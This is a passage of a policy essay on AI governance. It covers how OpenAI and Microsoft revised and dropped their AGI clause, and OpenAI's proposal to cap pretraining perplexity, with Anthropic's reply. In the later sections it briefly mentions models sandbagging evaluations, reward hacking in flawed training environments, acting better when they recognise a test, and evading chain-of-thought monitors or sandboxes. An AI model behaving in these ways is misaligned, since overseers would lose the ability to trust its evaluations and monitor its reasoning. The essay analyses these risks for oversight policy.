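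Even under the October 2025 terms, these remarks would probably have changed nothing, because the process began with a declaration by OpenAI and Brockman did not present his opinion as a declaration. After a formal declaration, however, the panel would have been deciding whether OpenAI still owed Microsoft a 20% share of its revenue. On a hypothetical yearly revenue of $50 billion, that share would be $10 billion a year.

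Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that the launch came 129 days after the April amendment, but concedes that the dates do not prove a motive. Still, because the amendment came first, Brockman could talk about AGI in September without starting a dispute with Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

### Money, exclusivity and intellectual property

The clause determined who could profit from a model and set no safety requirements for releasing it. OpenAI could have declared a system to be AGI and put it on sale the same day. Under the October terms, verified AGI would even have widened distribution, because OpenAI could then have offered the model through other companies' clouds. The October announcement came closest to a safety condition when it gave Microsoft rights to models after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but Microsoft did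 not explain what those guardrails were.

The clause also gave OpenAI an incentive to find that it had reached AGI, whereas a release gate rewards a developer for finding its model below the threshold. Microsoft stood to lose from a finding of AGI, so the two companies needed an outside judge. For most domain thresholds, no opposing party has money at stake, so no one has the standing to contest a developer's favorable finding about its own model.

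### Did vagueness defeat the clause?

A common explanation for the weakness of general intelligence levels is that they are vague. A rule that depends on a level is unenforceable if nobody can prove that a model has reached it. Leaders of both companies have made statements that support this explanation. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it "hasn't played out like that at all".

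But while OpenAI was the only judge, vagueness made the clause more powerful. Microsoft could not predict when OpenAI might invoke it or be sure of winning in court, so the threat gave OpenAI leverage in negotiations even though OpenAI never carried it out. Microsoft would have worried much less about a precise definition that was years from being met. If WIRED's sources are right, OpenAI understood this and kept the clause vague on purpose.

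The reported profit test also counts against the vagueness explanation. Accountants could have checked it once the two sides agreed on how to forecast profits, but it did not save the clause. Domain thresholds can also be vague and still lead to action. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity even though it had never said how many hardened systems count as "many".

The two revisions suggest that the consequences of declaring AGI mattered more to the companies than its definition. They could have clarified the definition and left the consequences unchanged. Instead, in October 2025 they added an expert panel to verify any declaration but also extended Microsoft's most valuable rights past AGI, and in April 2026 they replaced AGI with calendar dates and a cap on payments. The April change meant that Microsoft no longer risked losing its licence if AGI was declared, and that OpenAI could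 sell through Amazon and Google. According to Exame, it also suited OpenAI's plans for a stock market listing.

Vagueness still contributed to the clause's removal, because an unpredictable trigger is hard to plan around. Microsoft gave "greater predictability" as a benefit of the April amendment, which relies on a fixed date instead. But Microsoft would probably have fought a clear trigger just as hard once its technology business depended on OpenAI's models. The less likely alternative is that, if both companies could have predicted when AGI would arrive, they might have agreed on a price for it and kept the clause.

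The clause never restricted a release because it had no safeguard tied to AGI. That lack did little to weaken the clause as a contract, since neither company had signed it for protection against dangerous models, but it did make the clause easier to remove. Customers and the public lost no protection when the clause was removed in April, so they had little reason to object, and Microsoft and OpenAI needed only each other's consent. A safeguard would not have guaranteed the clause's survival, since Anthropic removed its own promise to pause without anyone else's consent.

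### A better definition and a neutral judge

A supporter of general levels could reply that the clause was a poor test of them because the definition was loose, one party controlled the declaration, and the consequences were commercial. A well-defined level with a neutral judge might bind a developer as firmly as any domain threshold.

The October 2025 panel was a partial trial of this idea, but within six months the companies removed most of what depended on it. The panel could only verify a declaration of AGI that OpenAI had chosen to make. If a release rule worked the same way, a developer could avoid restrictions by never declaring AGI, so the judge would need the power to begin a review and to test models before release.

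A definition precise enough to enforce is possible, though the choices behind it would decide many cases. Suppose that the judge lists every occupation in which a system works better than most professionals without supervision, and adds up the wages those occupations earn as a share of all wages. The system has reached AGI if

Σ wᵢ > 0.5

where wᵢ is the share of all wages that goes to occupation i on the list. Now imagine an economy in which desk work earns 70% of wages, and a system that qualifies in occupations earning 55% of desk wages but in no physical occupation. Its total is 0.55 × 0.7, or about 39%, so it is not AGI. If the definition excludes physical work, its total is 55% and it is. The Charter's wording permits either reading. Parties who settled the matter beforehand would leave the judge with a measurement to make, and much less to argue about.

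OpenAI already has a test that could supply part of this measurement. GDPval, published in September 2025, covers economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches found no GDPval result in Astra's launch announcement or system card. The test uses single tasks rather than whole jobs that last for months, so a high score would not have proved that Astra met the Charter's definition. But a neutral judge could have required OpenAI to run the test and publish the score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both announced that AGI had arrived, but neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

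The reply is right that a general level can constrain a developer if an outsider measures it and the developer cannot waive the consequences. Microsoft and OpenAI never tried this, so the history of the clause does not refute it. It is harder to decide what such a level should require, because, as with Astra, a developer could not learn from a general finding which abilities to limit. The finding would be more useful for guarding against loss of control, and an outside judge could test a model against OpenAI's tiers for that risk if OpenAI made them precise enough.

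## OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

To decide whether a system is AGI, an outside judge would need an agreed definition and results from dozens of occupations. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a general measure that is much easier to calculate. This measure, perplexity, is based on how well a model predicts text. He wants developers to agree on levels of this measure that none of them would pass until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

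Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November in a statement on OpenAI's website. They proposed two principles. The first would limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may exceed human intelligence. This limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. It could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The second principle would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

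Altman and Brockman want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, because OpenAI has found that its models became harder to monitor as they became more capable. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

### Loss and perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. To score it, a developer takes held-out text, which the model did not see in training, and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is

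L = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(tᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens and P(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so log-perplexity and loss are the same number. Lower is better.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The four penalties are 0.105, 0.511, 0.693 and 1.609, which average 0.73. The perplexity is e^0.73, or about 2.07. On average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

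OpenAI published log-perplexities, and converting them requires knowing the base of the logarithm. The software that trains language models normally calculates loss with natural logarithms, so the table is based on the assumption that OpenAI did the same.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
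| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A recent model with new mathematical abilities | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| The next range in which Pachocki expects major new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

With base-2 logarithms, the perplexities would run from 1.99 down to about 1.6, and the order of the models would be the same.

The differences look small because they are averages per token. The recent model's loss is 0.15 lower than GPT-4's, which over a passage of 100 tokens makes the correct text e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as probable.

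### Why a general limit might catch what domain tests miss

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text, and that later techniques, such as reinforcement learning, draw out latent abilities. For example, GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought reasoning well, and OpenAI then trained this ability further to make its reasoning models. If he is right, a limit on pretraining would restrict every dangerous ability at once, including those that nobody has thought of testing.

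The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. After an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. No developer's safety framework has a threshold for mathematics, so a sudden jump in a more dangerous field could also fall outside every domain gate. Something similar had already happened at Anthropic, whose policy had no cyber threshold when Claude Mythos Preview began finding flaws in every major operating system.

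Loss also stays useful for longer than most tests. GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks that separated GPT-2 from GPT-3, but developers can still compare models by loss. They can measure it at any point in pretraining, before a model can follow instructions or use tools, and can forecast it fairly well from smaller training runs. A developer could therefore know before starting a run that it was likely to pass a limit.

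Perplexity also avoids a weakness of training compute that is already a practical problem: compute understates a model's ability as methods improve. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in California's law, and many took far fewer.

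The other argument for a perplexity limit is that competing companies could coordinate around a shared number more easily than around several different definitions of "significant" uplift. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused its most capable models in September at a real cost, without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Pachocki also thinks companies have little time, since AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he had already written in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

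Pachocki's argument does not show where the limit should be. He stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at 0.91 or 0.76. That is a good reason to distrust a fixed list of domain tests, but it also means that nobody can say whether the danger begins at 0.70, at 0.60 or at a value that models have already passed. A domain threshold at least describes the event it is meant to prevent.

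### How closely domain abilities follow general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relies on this when it combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ability in a specific domain often rises with general ability. For example, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and Claude Opus 4 was stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 both overall and in biology.

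But the link is loose enough to affect how well a gate works. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, but the model was below High in AI self-improvement. A developer can also train a model for one field, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models that had done very well on written biology questions gave novices at most a modest advantage.

General measures also disagree with one another. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which measures finished models.

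| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. The difference comes mostly from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to reason at length. Across three Claude models released between 2024 and 2025, the score similarly rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. Epoch AI's figures suggest how much reinforcement learning contributes. The highest score has grown by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason.

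Kaplan chose comparisons that suit his argument, but over a longer period ability has risen as loss has fallen. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation with a loss of 0.99, and models with losses below 0.8 find flaws in hardened software. Loss seems to be a good guide to differences in ability between generations of models, but a poor one within a generation.

The size of a gain is also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but does not change in equal steps with it. Pachocki points out that some of any text is unpredictable, so loss can never reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but less than a third if it were 0.50. Limits spaced evenly along the scale could therefore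 allow much larger jumps in ability near the bottom.

### The limit applied to OpenAI's own models

OpenAI's published figures can be used to check what effect a limit would have had. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

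Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Yet during the same period, ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking became the first OpenAI models to receive a precautionary High rating in biology.

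If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at 0.90, just below GPT-4, then GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would all have been within the limit. GPT-4.5 would have broken it, although OpenAI did not rate that model High in biology and o3 was more capable overall. The rule would have stopped the wrong model while allowing work on reasoning models to continue towards the first High rating.

The measure fits OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings better. The curve bends in the same month that OpenAI first treated a model as High in that domain, and the models it rated Critical are on the steep decline that follows. A limit set at 0.80 in 2025 would probably have forced the company to stop and examine its models before or around the time they reached Critical. One bend and a few ratings cannot establish that loss predicts hacking ability, but they give some support to Pachocki's position.

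He could answer that the biology ability was already latent in GPT-4 and that OpenAI only drew it out later. That may well be true, but developers in 2023 would then have had to set the limit at a low enough level of ability to allow for whatever two years of reinforcement learning would add, and they had no way to estimate that. Domain testers face the same problem when they try to elicit a model's best performance, but they can repeat the test when someone finds a better technique, while a base model's loss stays the same.

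Some of the curve's shape may also come from how perplexity was measured. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures are not corrected for this. A tokeniser with a larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict, so the flat stretch could hide some progress. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its held-out data set is small.

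OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation. gw's Shortform (2026), a forum comment, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied all the delayed improvements at once. If so, the recent rate may not last, which would greatly affect the timing of any limit. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about four and a half months at the new rate and 2.7 years at the old one.

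### Comparing, cheating and checking

Two companies' published losses per token cannot be compared directly if their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.80 and about 0.62. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this difference would restrict Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for. They are right about the tokens, because dividing total loss by the number of characters would give both models in the example the same score.

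The choice of text is harder to correct for. OpenAI tests its models on held-out data from its own codebase, and a rival whose programmers write in a different style would have a higher loss on it. Anthropic has published its own loss curve, but Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, relays Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of the curves, because each company uses its own data and units. An independent body could solve most of this problem by running every model on the same set of texts, kept private so that developers couldn't train on them. This would also let someone outside OpenAI check the numbers.

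A developer could also deliberately raise its model's loss to stay within a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text very badly wherever a Z appeared. If one token in 200 contained the letter and each of these had a loss of 20 instead of 0.7, the average loss would rise by (20 − 0.7)/200, or about 0.1. A model that should score 0.70 would score 0.80 and lose almost nothing that its users care about. An auditor who could see the loss on each token would notice this trick, but could miss one that spread the extra loss more evenly across tokens.

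Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most plausible measures, and Larsen and colleagues consider it harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case. Domain evaluations can also be gamed, because a model can deliberately underperform on them. A developer would at least have to plan any cheating on loss before or during training.

Kaplan's objection about incentives is more serious, because it applies even if every company is honest. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he considers that a worse route because flawed training environments can reward a model for pursuing a score in ways nobody intended, and Anthropic has evidence that such environments contributed to some recent incidents.

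Anthropic's tests give this some support. In its automated assessments of misalignment, models with more pretraining scored lower, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the larger models are also better at recognising a test, so they may only look better behaved.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raised a similar worry before OpenAI made its proposal. It warned that governments were basing their laws on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Pachocki accepts the point. His list of weaknesses, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, includes the fact that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. Both he and Altman want developers to use perplexity together with other measurements, so an objection to perplexity alone does not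 defeat the proposal. But the proposal then depends mostly on measurements that OpenAI has not specified.

OpenAI has not specified a first limit either. Its statement of 30 November also does not say who would check compliance and sets no penalty, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Pachocki expects new abilities in the range of 0.68 to 0.70 and wants shared norms for testing such models by the time anyone first uses them, but he does not say that developers should stop there. Until someone chooses a number, the proposal constrains OpenAI less than its own framework does.

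### Limiting development or release

A perplexity limit would act earlier than the release gates in most company policies. It would keep the developer from making the model, so it could also prevent harm during training and internal use. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, and a sufficiently strict limit would have applied to it.

Limits on development and delays to release also affect competition differently. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count withholding finished models as slowing the frontier, because the developer's abilities keep growing. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. If American companies delayed their releases, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to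 learn from. Restrictions on development would probably shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that a limit on trained models does not stop research. A company could spend the pause finding better methods, then make a much larger jump once the limit was lifted. He prefers caps on computing power, or a required delay between training a model and deploying it. Larsen and colleagues also think other ways of slowing down would be better, but they think even a simple perplexity limit lasting a few months would be good.

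Anthropic announced on the day of Altman and Brockman's statement that it was postponing its next training run from November to January. No score triggered the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date, will not see when training starts and cannot check whether the work is ready. The blog also found that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a prospectus filed on 26 October. The delay is more believable because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, but Anthropic alone still decides when it ends.

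A shared limit would improve on this if an outside party could measure it. Altman and Brockman's criterion of monitorability could then determine when training resumed, although it would need a test as definite as the limit. Kaplan expects this to be difficult. Stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. He still thinks developers could detect specific misconduct, such as an escape from a sandbox, if they made their monitors more capable as their models grew.

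Kaplan instead proposes tracking loss along with the finished model's ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would add embedded outside auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Three of the four measurements are general or concern loss of control, so the two companies mostly disagree about which general measures to use.

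General and domain measures could work together because they serve different purposes. For example, developers might agree on a limit of 0.70, and one of them might plan a run that it expects to reach 0.68. That developer would have to pause at 0.70 and show an outside body that its monitors catch nearly all of a set of planted misbehaviours. It would also give the unfinished model some quick reinforcement learning and run early tests in biology and cybersecurity. If the monitors passed, training would continue. Once the model was finished, the domain results would determine whether the public or only vetted defenders could use its hacking skills.

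In this arrangement, the general limit would only have to make the developer pause and check for danger, so it could be imprecise. Pausing too early would delay the developer by a few weeks. Google already does something similar on a small scale, since it may repeat a domain assessment after a large jump on general benchmarks. The developer would also need a second trigger, based on the finished model's ability, to catch progress like that from GPT-4o to o3, which a limit on loss would have missed entirely.
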